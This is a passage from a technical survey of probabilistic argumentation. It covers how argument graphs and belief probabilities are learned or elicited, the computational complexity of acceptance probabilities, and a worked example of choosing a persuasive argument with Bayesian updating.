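When an argument is labelled "in", any attack it makes on itself also loses credit. An attack remains possible until its credit falls below 0, and the final graph includes only attacks with positive credit.

In their example, B attacks C, and C and D attack each other. Five observations are enough to recover this graph:

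| Observation | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in | out | in |
| 2 | in | out | absent |
| 3 | in | out | absent |
| 4 | absent | undecided | undecided |
| 5 | absent | in | absent |

The first observation rules out any attack between B and D, but it doesn't show which of them defeated C. The second shows that B defeats C, because D is absent and only B could have done it. The third repeats the second and raises the credit of B's attack from 1 to 2. The fourth gives credit to the attacks between C and D, but it isn't conclusive alone, since C and D would also both be undecided if C attacked itself and D. The fifth rules that out, because C is accepted when it is alone.

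An observer who can choose which arguments are present needs to see each argument alone and each pair together, which takes n(n + 1)/2 observations for n arguments, or 21 for six. Even then, the observer cannot tell some graphs apart. For example, if A attacks itself and B, adding an attack from B to A never changes a label.

Riveret and Governatori tested the algorithm on 100 artificial distributions over the labellings of one graph with 12 arguments. Twelve arguments allow 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets of attacks. Fewer than a hundred distinct labellings were enough to recover the graph, and recovery was exact whenever the entropy was above 2, about that of seven equally likely labellings. With up to 100 arguments, the learned graphs scored above 0.99 out of 1 for reproducing the observed labels. But a run could stop once the algorithm had confirmed every true attack and at most ten possible attacks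 remained undecided, and a real observer couldn't check the first condition.

People are also harder to learn from than these simulations. The rules assume that the opponent always follows grounded semantics, so one careless answer can cause a real attack to be discarded. Riveret and Governatori hope that numerical credits will make these errors easier to handle in later work. Most participants in the flu-vaccine study never changed their verdict on the main claim, so a method that learns from changing verdicts would have had little to learn from.

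The credits aren't probabilities either. A credit of 2 means that two observations pointed the same way, and the method assumes that each attack is either always present or always absent. The method can supply the attacks for a constellation model, with the probabilities coming from how often each set of arguments appears. The result is a distribution over full subgraphs, with no uncertainty about the attacks.

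### Starting from premises and rules

A modeller without data can instead base the probabilities on the contents of the arguments. In an example from Rienstra, a driver is planning a road trip in a car with room for three passengers. Anne certainly wants to come. Bob wants to come with probability 0.5, Chris with 0.6 and David with 0.7, independently of each other. Chris and David are both in love with Anne, so the driver has decided that if both of them come, she can't.

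Rienstra's rules generate thirteen arguments, but only three of the rules are uncertain, so the driver needs only three probabilities. Two arguments count against Anne's coming. The first, that the other three fill the car, requires all three to want to come, which has probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21. The second requires only Chris and David to want to come, which has probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Under grounded semantics, the argument that Anne will come is accepted exactly when neither objection is present. The first objection never appears without the second, so the probability of acceptance is 1 − 0.42 = 0.58. Treating the objections as independent would give 0.79 × 0.58 ≈ 0.46.

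Nobody can readily say how likely the ninth argument is to be present, but the driver can find out the three probabilities by asking Bob, Chris and David. Their wishes may not be independent, though, because Bob might want to come only if Chris does. *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation* handles this by starting with a probability for every combination of rules, which takes seven numbers for three uncertain rules.

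Degrees of belief in arguments can also come from their premises. In Hunter's 2013 work on arguments in classical logic, a person has a probability distribution over possible states of the world, and an argument's degree is the probability that all its premises are true. Suppose the friend gives 0.3 to a strike that stops the trains, 0.2 to a strike that doesn't, and 0.5 to no strike. An argument that depends on a strike having stopped the trains gets 0.3, and one that depends only on there being a strike gets 0.5. If one argument's conclusion contradicts a premise of another, no state of the world makes all the premises of both true. Their degrees therefore sum to at most 1, so coherence doesn't have to be imposed separately.

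### Marking doubts without numbers

A modeller may know which elements of the graph she is unsure about but not what probabilities to assign them. She can then use an *incomplete argumentation framework*, which only marks elements as certain or uncertain. Each way of including or omitting the uncertain elements gives a graph called a *completion*, and the modeller checks which arguments are accepted in some completions and which in all of them.

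In the metro example, she can mark L and the attack from T to S as uncertain, and the completions are then the same four graphs as before. The friend accepts W, the proposal to walk, in three of them. He accepts M, the proposal to take the metro, in none, so under grounded semantics she can rule M out whatever the probabilities are. The result for W is less useful, because an argument accepted in some completions but not all can have any acceptance probability strictly between 0 and 1, provided that each completion has a positive probability, so she can't tell 0.58 from 0.01.

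In *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises*, Proietti and Yuste-Ginel use completions to compare doubt about whole arguments with doubt about their parts. They work mainly with ASPIC+, a formal system that builds arguments from premises and rules, and ask which sets of graphs can arise when the opponent may or may not use certain premises or rules. The uncertain rules can include those that allow no exceptions, since the opponent may still fail to apply one.

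They show that uncertain rules make an attack uncertain only by making its arguments uncertain. If two completions contain the same two arguments, the attacks between those arguments are the same in both. The modeller therefore has to express her doubt about whether T attacks S in another way. She can replace S with two arguments, one that the strike stops the trains and the other that decent people don't ride during a strike. T attacks only the first, and she is unsure which one the friend has.

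He presumably meant one and not the other, which leads to another difficulty. An incomplete framework can include a condition that two arguments never occur together. Uncertain rules can't produce this pattern, because if some rules give the first argument and others give the second, using all of them gives both. A modeller can still exclude this case by giving the combined rules a probability of zero. But if that probability is calculated by multiplying separate probabilities for the rules, it is zero only when one of them is zero.

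Uncertain rules can produce other patterns that a simple list of uncertain arguments can't. Suppose the friend may or may not accept the step from p to q, but certainly accepts the step from q to r. He then has both the argument for q and the argument for r, or neither. Two arguments can also guarantee a third. Someone who has the arguments "it's late, so there are no buses" and "there's a strike, so there's no metro" can also argue "there are no buses and no metro, so we have to walk", if he certainly accepts the last step. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel claimed in 2023 that dependencies triggered by a single argument were enough, but they correct this in their newer paper.

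Deriving graphs from uncertain premises or rules also limits which patterns of arguments can occur. The argument for walking, for example, contains the other two, so it can't occur without them. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel show that uncertain rules can't generate a pattern of just three arguments in which a and b together guarantee c but c may also occur alone. They also show that uncertain rules in ASPIC+ can produce more patterns than uncertain premises can. A modeller who derives her graphs from an opponent's possible premises can therefore represent fewer kinds of uncertainty than one who lists the graphs directly, though she may never need the patterns she loses.

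### Reading links from text

If the opponent has written something down, a program can look for arguments and links in the text, which Hunter mentions as a way to construct argument graphs automatically. *From Argumentation to Deliberation* (2025) instead selects concepts from ConceptNet, a database of commonsense knowledge, to represent perspectives on an issue, and identifies the stance an argument takes towards each. The aim is to find perspectives on which people in a debate agree or disagree, so that they can look for a consensus.

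The stances of two arguments aren't enough to show how the arguments are linked. In the flu-vaccine dialogue, one speaker says a shot would keep hospital staff healthy, and the other says a mask is enough. Both remarks favour protecting staff from flu, yet the second counts against the first. A program that compared only their stances towards health would probably miss the conflict.

Programs that classify links directly may give a confidence score with each answer, which the modeller might use as the probability of an attack. The scores must at least be *calibrated*, which means that about 80% of the links with a score of 0.8 are attacks. Even small calibration errors matter because they compound when the product formula multiplies the scores. Suppose a program gives five attacks a score of 0.9 each but is right only 70% of the time at that score. The product of the scores is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,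 but the true frequencies give 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17. The program's errors may also be correlated, since misreading one sentence can affect every link to it.

The test result also depends on which answers count as correct. Suppose 60% of annotators see an attack in each of a hundred pairs, and the test counts the majority's answer as correct. A program that gives every pair a score of 1 then appears perfectly calibrated, although 40% of annotators disagree with it on each pair. A score meant to estimate the chance that a reader sees the attack has to be compared with the share of annotators who see it. The flu-vaccine results show how uninformative majority answers can be, since a program that used only the speaker's identity would have matched nearly all of them.

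### Asking people what they believe

The epistemic approach seems to need much less data. For six statements, a modeller needs only six degrees of belief, which she can collect directly with a questionnaire. But respondents usually choose words such as "agree", and someone has to convert these into numbers. Polberg and Hunter spaced their seven answers equally, and this choice affects whether people's beliefs count as coherent. A modeller could check the spacing by having the same people use the scale for events with known frequencies, such as drawing a red card. She can also repeat her calculation with other spacings and keep only the conclusions that don't change.

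Six degrees of belief also don't determine a full belief distribution, which takes 63 numbers. This matters in Hunter's medical example, which includes the constraint that if a doctor's belief in an alternative disease is above 0.8, and the belief that the patient has at least one of two symptoms is below 0.2, then belief in the original disease must be below 0.2. Suppose the doctor believes in the alternative disease to degree 0.9 and in each symptom to degree 0.15. If the symptoms always occur together, the belief that there is at least one is 0.15 and the constraint applies. If they never occur together, it is 0.3 and the constraint doesn't apply. To distinguish these cases, the questionnaire would need a question about the two symptoms together.

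People may also be unable or unwilling to rate every argument. Hunter and Thimm suggest filling the gaps with the highest-entropy distribution that matches the reported degrees of belief and satisfies a chosen postulate. This is the most evenly spread such distribution, so it adds as little as possible to what the person has said.

The friend outside the restaurant makes a good test, because his actual degrees of belief are known from the earlier example. Suppose he reports only some of them:

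| What he reports and what the modeller assumes | T | S | M | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| his actual beliefs | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| T reported, coherent | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| T and M reported, coherent | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| T and M reported, coherent and semi-optimistic | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In the second row, coherence limits S to 0.3, because T attacks it and has a degree of 0.7. Nothing forces M or W away from 0.5. In the third row, he has also said he dislikes the metro, but W is still at 0.5. Coherence sets only upper limits, so this method never raises an unreported argument above 0.5. In Hunter and Thimm's example, one of three arguments has a degree of 0.4 and the completion gives the others 0.5 each, as it would if there were no attacks.

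To infer that the friend would rather walk, the modeller needs a postulate that sets lower limits on belief. The *semi-optimistic* postulate applies the optimistic inequality only to arguments that have an attacker, so it does not constrain unattacked arguments such as T. With M at 0.2, W must now have a degree of exactly 0.8, which is close to the friend's actual 0.7.

The method works best when the average of any two permitted distributions is also permitted, because only one permitted distribution then has the highest entropy. Coherent beliefs meet this condition, but rational ones don't. Hunter and Thimm say that ternary beliefs also meet it, but the average of 0 and 0.5 is 0.25, which isn't a ternary value. If the reports themselves break the postulate, no completion exists, and the modeller must either change the reports or give up the postulate.

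A modeller with many respondents can try to learn the constraints from their answers. *A Filtering-based General Approach to Learning Rational Constraints of Epistemic Graphs* (Chi, 2022) identifies two limitations in Hunter's framework for learning constraints from crowdsourced data. The learned constraints reflect only what people reported and do not account for the standards of rationality in the epistemic graph. They also represent only whether someone believes an argument, not how strongly. Chi's method is meant to overcome both limitations, and the main obstacle is the amount of computation.

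With six arguments, there are 480 possible rules in which belief in two arguments determines belief in a third, if each condition is either "above 0.5" or "below 0.5". If each condition can use any of the six boundaries between seven levels of agreement, there are 103,680. Data from forty respondents can't distinguish between that many rules, so some will fit by chance.

A rule can also fit the data even if neither belief influences the other. In the flu-vaccine survey, 90% of participants agreed with B at every step. The rule "anyone who believes X also believes B" would tend to hold for about 90% of people who believe X, even if X had nothing to do with B. A learner should at least check whether B is more common among people who believe X than among participants overall. Even if it is, a third belief, such as general trust in doctors, may explain both.

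All of this assumes that everyone is rating the same arguments. Participants who saw a preservative as a kind of stabiliser were rating a different argument from those who saw a contradiction, although both groups read the same words. The modeller can average their ratings, but the average doesn't measure belief in either argument. To check a postulate about attacks, she also needs to know which attacks the person recognises, so she needs the relation questions as well as the ratings. Hunter and colleagues suggest adding constellation probabilities to epistemic graphs to represent people who may not have some of the arguments. The modeller would then need the data that both approaches require.

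### How firm is the number?

Suppose one modeller asked 5 people whether T attacks S, and 3 said yes. Another asked 100 people, and 60 said yes. Both might use 0.6, but the second has much better evidence. *Research Note on Uncertain Probabilities and Abstract Argumentation* (Baroni, Cerutti and colleagues, 2022) represents this difference with a *beta distribution*, which spreads probability over the possible values of an unknown probability. The paper is motivated by the language of climate reports, which describe a finding as "likely" and add "medium confidence".

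A beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, which act as counts of the evidence for and against. A modeller with no initial opinion starts both at 1 and adds her observations to them. The mean is m = α/(α + β), and the variance is m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1).

| Answers | Parameters | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 yes, 2 no | 4 and 3 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| 60 yes, 40 no | 61 and 41 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

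To predict whether one stranger sees the attack, the first modeller needs only the mean of her estimate, 0.57. The spread matters when she makes several predictions from the same estimate. The chance that two strangers both see the attack is 0.36, not the 0.33 she would get by squaring the mean, because the first stranger's answer is also evidence about the second. She can also use the spread to judge when it would be worth asking more people.

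To compute an argument's probability of acceptance, Baroni and colleagues find the extensions of the full graph and add up the probabilities of those that contain the argument. If a attacks b and each has a probability of 0.5, b belongs to no admissible set of the full graph, so its probability of acceptance under admissible semantics is 0. In the constellation approach it is 0.25, the probability of the graph that contains b but not a. A constellation modeller can therefore use beta distributions for her inputs, but she can't use this calculation unchanged.

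However confident we are in the listed probabilities, an opponent may have an argument that nobody has listed. The friend whose phone was stolen on the metro has one, and a more precise estimate for the attack from T to S won't reveal it. Open questions can help, as they did in the flu-vaccine survey. A standard statistical method, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, then estimates the chance that the next person will give a new reason. If forty people each give one reason, and twelve of these reasons come up only once, that chance is about 12 ÷ 40 = 0.3.

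The modeller could add a placeholder argument with that probability to her graph, but she would still have to guess what it attacks. Letting it attack M allows for the stolen phone, but if the friend's unmentioned reason is that his feet hurt, it should attack W.

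## How hard are the probabilities to compute?

After choosing her probabilities, the modeller still has to add up the right ones. In the metro example she had two doubts and four graphs, and each further doubt can double the number of graphs. Thirty uncertain arguments give more than a billion graphs, and fifty give about 10¹⁵. A computer that evaluated a million graphs per second would take 18 minutes for thirty and 36 years for fifty.

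Uncertain attacks add fewer graphs, because an attack can exist only in graphs that contain both of the arguments it connects, but the growth is still exponential. The independence assumption means the modeller has to supply fewer numbers, but it doesn't reduce the number of graphs, so she needs a way to compute the total without going through every graph.

### Probabilities as counts

Popescu and Wallner explain the difficulty with a special case. Suppose every attack is certain and each of n arguments is present with probability 0.5. Every subgraph then has the same probability, 0.5ⁿ. The probability that a set is an extension is 0.5ⁿ times the number of subgraphs in which it is an extension, so a method for computing the probability would also count those subgraphs.

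Counting solutions can be hard even when each one is easy to check. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains problems of counting solutions, where a computer can check each proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The standard example is counting the ways to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. This problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class, and researchers presume that no polynomial-time method exists for it.

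A small invented graph shows how such a formula can become a question about acceptance. The two friends could share a taxi with Anne, Bob and Carl, who each come independently with probability 0.5. One objection to the taxi is that it costs too much for two people. "Anne is coming", "Bob is coming" and "Carl is coming" each attack this objection. The other objection is that Anne and Bob will quarrel. "Anne isn't coming" and "Bob isn't coming" each attack it. "Anne is coming" attacks "Anne isn't coming", and "Bob is coming" attacks "Bob isn't coming".

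Under grounded semantics, the proposal to take a taxi is accepted if at least one of the three comes and Anne and Bob don't both come. This holds in five of the eight cases, so the acceptance probability is 0.625. Multiplying this probability by 8 gives the number of ways to satisfy both conditions. Any list of such conditions translates into a graph in the same way, with one objection per condition. A fast method for computing acceptance probabilities would therefore also be a fast way to count the solutions to any such list.

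The taxi graph has no cycles, and its grounded extension is easy to find once we know who is coming, so the only difficulty is the number of combinations. Popescu and Wallner prove that counting the subgraphs in which an argument is accepted remains #P-complete on graphs without cycles, under grounded, complete, stable and admissible semantics. This is unusual, because many other problems about argument graphs become easy when there are no cycles.

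### When there is a shortcut

*On the Complexity of Probabilistic Abstract Argumentation* (Fazzinga, Flesca and Parisi, 2013) showed that, assuming independence, the difficulty of computing a set's probability depends sharply on the semantics. The hard cases are FP^#P-complete, where FP^#P is the class of problems that a polynomial-time program could solve if it could also get instant answers to #P problems.

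| Semantics | Checking a set in one known graph | Probability that the set is an extension |
|---|---|---|
| admissible, stable | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| complete, grounded | polynomial time | FP^#P-complete |
| preferred, ideal | already hard | FP^#P-complete |

(The ideal extension is the largest admissible set contained in every preferred extension.)

The difference between the first two rows comes from the attacks among arguments outside the set. *Efficiently Estimating the Probability of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation* (Fazzinga, Flesca and Parisi, 2013) uses an example about a party on Saturday. Argument a is that friends will enjoy the party, b is a forecast of rain, and c is a forecast of sun. Arguments a, b and c are present with probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. When a and b are both present, b attacks a with probability 0.9. The two forecasts always attack each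 other when both are present.

To find the probability that {a} is admissible, we can consider each of the other arguments separately. The argument a must be present, which has probability 0.9. The rain forecast must be either absent (0.3) or present without attacking a (0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07), which has probability 0.37 in total. The sun forecast never attacks a, so it contributes a factor of 1. The result is 0.9 × 0.37 × 1 = 0.333.

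In general, an outside argument is harmless if it is absent, if it is present but doesn't attack the set, or if it attacks the set and the set attacks it back. For each outside argument, the modeller adds the probabilities of these three cases. She then multiplies all the sums together with the probability that the set is present and free of conflict. A thousand outside arguments need only a thousand sums. The calculation for stable sets is similar, except that each outside argument must be absent or attacked by the set.

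A complete extension must also contain every argument it defends, so the outside arguments depend on each other. If c is absent, b must be absent too, because otherwise b would have no attackers and would belong in the set. If c is present, b must be present to attack it, and b must not attack a. The probability that {a} is complete is therefore 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.229. The calculation is easy with two outside arguments, but in a large graph each one may depend on several others, which in turn depend on more.

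Sometimes only a few outside arguments cause this problem. If the attacks are all certain, arguments attacked by the set can't affect whether it is complete, and arguments that attack the set without being attacked back must be absent for it to be complete. The search only has to cover arguments that neither attack the set nor are attacked by it. *Formulating Semantics of Probabilistic Argumentation by Characterizing Subgraphs* describes a method for complete and preferred semantics whose running time grows exponentially with the number of these arguments. In its tests, the method ran faster on graphs with more attacks and for larger sets, whereas existing methods slowed down.

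The modeller usually wants the probability that her opponent accepts a single argument, which is harder to compute than the probability of a given set. She can't add the probabilities of all the sets that contain the argument, because one graph can have several such sets. In the party example, {c} is admissible with probability 0.2 and {a, c} with probability 0.18. These add up to 0.38, but c is present with probability only 0.2. *Credulous and skeptical acceptability in probabilistic abstract argumentation* (Fazzinga, Flesca and Furfaro, 2018) shows that computing the acceptance probability is FP^#P-complete under all the usual semantics, apart from some trivial cases. For example, the probability that an argument belongs to every admissible set is always zero, because the empty set is always admissible.

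FP^#P is too coarse to show that acceptance is harder, so Popescu and Wallner compare the underlying counting problems. For complete semantics, counting the subgraphs in which a given set is an extension is #P-complete. Counting those in which a given argument is accepted is #·NP-complete, and the same holds for admissible and stable semantics. In a #·NP problem, checking even one case can require a hard search, which here means searching a subgraph for an extension that contains the argument. Grounded semantics avoids this search because every graph has exactly one grounded extension, which is easy to construct.

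Listing the possible graphs explicitly also makes the probabilities easier to compute. Fazzinga, Flesca and Furfaro (2019), in *Complexity of Fundamental Problems in Probabilistic Abstract Argumentation*, describe a lawyer whose clients, Mary and Marc, both deny taking part in a robbery. A witness, Ann, may testify against them. The lawyer considers four graphs, one with probability 0.1 and three with probability 0.3 each. The two denials together form an admissible set in the first graph and in one of the others, so the probability that they are admissible is 0.4. The work is proportional to the number of graphs listed, and computing the probability of acceptance under grounded semantics takes polynomial time. This is consistent with the earlier results because a list equivalent to thirty independent uncertain arguments would have about a billion entries.

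Fazzinga and colleagues also study a more compact way to describe dependence, in which hidden independent variables determine which arguments and attacks are present. For example, two arguments that always appear together can share a variable. The probability that a set is admissible or stable still takes polynomial time to compute if only the arguments depend on each other, but the problem becomes FP^#P-complete if only the attacks do. The harder case is relevant to the flu-vaccine survey, where the attacks were correlated.

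Supports also remove the shortcut. Fazzinga and colleagues found in 2018 that, in bipolar graphs with independent probabilities, it is FP^#P-complete to compute even the probability that a set is admissible or stable. An outside argument can attack the set through a chain of supports, so its effect depends on which other arguments and supports are present.

### Working through the graph in pieces

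To make some cases manageable, Popescu and Wallner first look for arguments whose status never varies. An argument that is certain to be present and has no attackers is always in, and any argument it is certain to attack is out whenever present. If an argument's only attacker is out in this way, the argument is in whenever it is present, so its acceptance probability equals its probability of being present.

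They use a *tree decomposition* for what remains. This groups the arguments into overlapping sets called bags, which are connected in a tree. Both ends of every attack must share at least one bag, and the bags that contain a given argument must be connected. The *width* of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the *tree-width* of a graph is the smallest width of any of its decompositions. A graph shaped like a tree has tree-width 1, while a graph of n arguments in which every pair is linked has tree-width n − 1.

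Their earlier example, a ring of a, b, c and d with e attached to d, has a decomposition with the bags {a, b, c}, {a, c, d} and {d, e}, so its width is 2. The algorithm moves through the bags and adds or removes one argument at a time. It keeps a table in which each row contains a possible subgraph of the current bag, labels for its arguments, a note of which labels it has already justified, and a probability. To find the probability that {a, c, e} is a complete extension, it could proceed as follows:

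1. Add a. It belongs to the set, so it must be present and in. There is one row, with probability 0.8.
2. Add b, which is certainly present and must be out because it is in conflict with a. The attack from a to b has probability 0.7, so there are now two rows, with probabilities 0.56 and 0.24. In the second row, nothing yet justifies labelling b out.
3. Add c, which must also be present and in. The probabilities become 0.504 and 0.216. Since c attacks b, the label of b now has a justification in both rows.
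4. Remove b. All its neighbours have appeared, so the algorithm can check its label for the last time. The two rows then differ only in whether a attacked b, which no longer matters, so the algorithm merges them into one row with probability 0.72.
5. Add d, which is out because a and c attack it. Remove a and c.
6. Add e, which must be in. The two uncertain attacks between d and e give four rows, with a total probability of 0.72. Removing d and e merges these rows, and the answer is 0.72.

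The merging in steps 4 and 6 reduces the work. Where two branches of the tree meet, the algorithm multiplies the probabilities of matching rows and divides by the factor that both branches have counted. The number of rows can grow exponentially with the size of the bags, but for bags of a fixed size, the total work grows linearly with the number of bags.

Popescu and Wallner tested two versions of the method, one using floating-point numbers, which computers round, and one using exact fractions. The tests used random grids 3 to 7 arguments wide and 5 to 150 long, with 28 grids of each width. A grid's tree-width is at most its width. Neighbouring arguments had a mutual attack, a one-way attack or no attack. Each run had a limit of 300 seconds.

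| Grid width | Median seconds, rounded | Timeouts, rounded | Median seconds, exact | Timeouts, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5 | 0 | 11.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 0 | 24.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 66.4 | 0 | 71.8 | 0 |
| 6 | 17.4 | 8 | 13.5 | 9 |
| 7 | 32.8 | 10 | 33.7 | 11 |

The largest grids of width 5 have 750 arguments. The medians drop at width 6 because they include only the runs that finished. A general logic solver that only counted the subgraphs timed out on at least 21 of the 28 grids at every width.

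The exact version is worth the small amount of extra computation. In four cases the rounded version gave a probability of 0 when the true value was slightly higher, and in another it gave 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ instead of 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. These errors could mislead anyone comparing two unlikely sets, though few modellers would care about probabilities that small.

Graphs of real conversations may not resemble long, narrow grids. In the flu-vaccine survey, the most common answer for every pair of statements was some kind of link, so a graph of eight statements could have a tree-width of 7. But such graphs are small. If the six statements of Dialogue 1 are certain to be in the graph, and each of the 15 pairs has either a one-way attack in a known direction or no link, there are 32,768 possible graphs, which a computer can list. Under the same assumptions, the eight statements of Dialogue 2 give about 268 million.

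The algorithm also computes the probability of a set rather than the probability that a single argument is accepted. If it let the other arguments take any label, it would count a subgraph once for every complete labelling that labels the argument "in". Popescu and Wallner leave this problem to future work. It shouldn't arise on acyclic graphs, since each subgraph has only one complete labelling.

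### Estimating by random draws

Li and colleagues avoid the full sum by using Monte Carlo simulation. Their program builds a random subgraph by including each argument with its own probability, then each attack between the included arguments with its own probability. It checks whether the result in question holds in that subgraph, and repeats the process many times. The estimated probability is the share of these subgraphs in which the result holds.

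To decide when to stop, they use a confidence interval. For an error of at most ε with about 95% confidence, the number of draws N must satisfy

N > 4p(1 − p)/ε² − 4, where p = (X + 2)/(N + 4)

and X is the number of draws so far in which the result held. The extra 2 and 4 prevent the program from stopping too soon. After one draw the plain share is either 0 or 1, which would make p(1 − p) zero and suggest that no more draws were necessary.

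| Probability being estimated | Draws for an error of 0.01 | Draws for an error of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 10,000 | about 40,000 |
| 0.9 | about 3,600 | about 14,400 |
| 0.99 | about 400 | about 1,600 |

The formula for the number of draws doesn't include the size of the graph, so a larger graph doesn't need more draws, though each one takes longer to generate and evaluate. In tests on graphs of 1 to 16 arguments, with grounded semantics and every attack certain, sampling became faster than the exact method at about 13 arguments for an error of 0.01 and about 15 for an error of 0.005. This is roughly as expected, since 13 uncertain arguments give 8,192 subgraphs and 15 give 32,768, close to the largest numbers of draws in the table. Sampling avoids evaluating every subgraph, but under preferred semantics even one can be hard to evaluate.

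An error of 0.01 is small when the probability is 0.58, but it makes the estimate useless when the probability is 0.001. If no draw produces the result, the rule stops after about 280 draws and the estimate is 0. Estimating a probability of 0.001 to within a tenth of its value would take about 400,000 draws.

Fazzinga, Flesca and Parisi reduce the number of draws by combining sampling with the shortcut for admissible sets. Every complete, grounded or preferred extension is admissible, so they compute the exact probability that the set is admissible and draw only from subgraphs in which it is. They then multiply the share of successful draws by that probability. In the party example, {a} is admissible with probability 0.333, so ordinary sampling would waste two thirds of its draws on subgraphs where {a} can't be complete.

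In their tests, on graphs of 12 to 40 arguments, this method needed on average 55% as many draws and 60% as much time as the original. A simpler version, which draws from subgraphs where the set is conflict-free, needed 65% as many draws and 70% as much time. The multiplication also shrinks the error, which helps most with unlikely sets. But the method starts from a given set, so it doesn't directly help a modeller who wants to know about one argument.

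### Computing with degrees of belief

The epistemic approach also has an exponential problem, because a belief distribution over n arguments assigns a number to each of 2ⁿ sets. A modeller may want to know whether the degrees of belief her friend reports fit her chosen postulates, and what they imply about his other beliefs. Potyka (2018), in *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation*, proved that such questions take polynomial time for a useful class of constraints, although researchers had conjectured that they were intractable.

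His *linear atomic constraints* limit a weighted sum of degrees of belief in single arguments. Coherence is one example, since it requires P(a) + P(b) ≤ 1. The founded and optimistic postulates also have this form, as does the condition that a person must believe an argument at least as strongly as any argument that supports it.

These constraints involve only single arguments, so two distributions with the same degrees of belief satisfy the same constraints. Any list of degrees between 0 and 1 comes from at least one distribution, the one in which the arguments are independent. The modeller can therefore ignore the sets and solve for the degrees directly with linear programming, a standard method for finding the highest or lowest value that linear constraints allow. With forty arguments, she has forty unknowns instead of about a trillion.

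The class is hard to extend. Potyka shows that if a constraint can join two others with "or", even deciding whether all the constraints can hold together becomes intractable. Suppose the constraints require P(x) ≤ 0 or P(x) ≥ 1 for each argument x. Every degree must then be 0 or 1, so P(x) + P(y) + P(z) ≥ 1 requires at least one of the three arguments to be true. Constraints like these can encode any logical formula, so checking them is as hard as deciding whether the formula can be true.

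The rational postulate needs such an "or", because it requires either the attacker or its target to have a degree of at most 0.5. Jill's rule about the travel app and the stranger needs one too. Constraints on the belief that at least one of two arguments holds, like the one about two symptoms in Hunter's medical example, also make the problem intractable. The most expressive epistemic graphs therefore have no guarantee of a fast answer, though small ones may still be easy to solve.

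Even within the easy class, the modeller may want to know more than how strongly her friend believes each argument, such as how strongly the friend believes two arguments together. The constraints usually don't determine this. Potyka shows that she can compute it in polynomial time if she chooses the highest-entropy distribution, but warns that this choice builds in strong independence assumptions. Those assumptions are why the highest-entropy distribution for the metro graph gave some probability to taking the metro and walking together.

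Rienstra and colleagues keep some of the dependence by splitting the graph into groups of arguments that can reach each other along the attacks. Each group then needs probabilities only for its own labels, given the labels of its outside attackers. Their example about eating out has seven arguments with three possible labels each, and splitting it into its four groups reduces the numbers needed from 2,186 for a full distribution to 58. There is no reduction if every argument can reach every other, since there is then only one group.

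Linear constraints can also describe new information. *Polynomial-time Updates of Epistemic States in a Fragment of Probabilistic Epistemic Argumentation* (2019) defines an operator that takes a person's current belief distribution and a set of such constraints, and returns a new distribution that satisfies them when possible. When the friend feels the first drops of rain, the modeller can give the operator the constraint that his belief in walking is 0.4, along with any earlier constraints she wants to keep.

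Most of the computation in the constellation approach goes into working out what the friend would accept in each graph he might have. The epistemic approach is not a quicker way to do this calculation. It uses linear programming to quickly find which degrees of belief are compatible with what he has reported, and the result is often a wide range.

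## How does a speaker use the model to choose what to say?

Outside the restaurant, the modeller has time for one argument to persuade her friend to walk home. She adds each argument she might use to every graph he might have, scores it by its acceptance probability, and uses the one with the highest score. Hunter and Thimm formalised this kind of choice as an *argumentation lottery*, in which each move has several possible outcomes with known probabilities and the speaker picks the move with the best expected result.

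Suppose she has two candidates:

- g1: The evening is warm, so walking will be pleasant.
- g2: The river path is beautiful, so walking will be pleasant.

The objection to g1 is that rain is forecast. She thinks there is a 0.3 probability that he has seen the forecast, and if he has, he will certainly count it against g1. So g1 stands with probability 0.7. The objection to g2 is that the river path has no lamps. She thinks there is a 0.6 probability that he knows this, but he may not mind the dark, so she gives only a 0.4 probability that he would count it as an objection if he knew. He therefore rejects g2 with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and g2 stands with probability 0.76. She should talk about the river, because g2 is more likely to stand than g1.

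Before she can, he complains that his own street is badly lit. She thinks that someone who minds the dark would say this with probability 0.9, and someone who doesn't with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the remark and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The probability that he minds the dark becomes

0.4 × 0.9 ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.36 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.86.

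His complaint tells her nothing about whether he knows the river path or has seen the forecast, so those probabilities stay the same.

| Does he know there are no lamps? | Does he mind the dark? | Before the remark | After it | Does he accept g2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.24 | 0.51 | no |
| yes | no | 0.36 | 0.09 | yes |
| no | yes | 0.16 | 0.34 | yes |
| no | no | 0.24 | 0.06 | yes |

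The score of g2 falls to about 0.49, while g1 stays at 0.7, so she should now mention the weather.

A much weaker hint would also have changed her choice. g1 becomes the better argument once the probability that he minds the dark exceeds 0.5. A remark would raise that probability from 0.4 to above 0.5 if someone who minds the dark were more than 1.5 times as likely to make it as someone who doesn't. When two scores are this close, it may be better to ask. If she had asked at the start whether he minds the dark, and he had answered truthfully, she could have used g1 if he minded and g2 if he didn't. Her chance of success would have been 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.88, compared with 0.76 without the question.

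Most of g2's remaining score comes from the third row, where the friend would mind the dark but doesn't know about the lamps. In that case, he would agree at the restaurant but change his mind at the river. If she wants an agreement that lasts, she should leave that row out, which lowers g2's score to 0.14. Whether to exploit someone's ignorance is also a question of honesty, and Hunter notes that dialogue strategies range from cooperating without revealing too much to manipulating people by being "economical with the truth".

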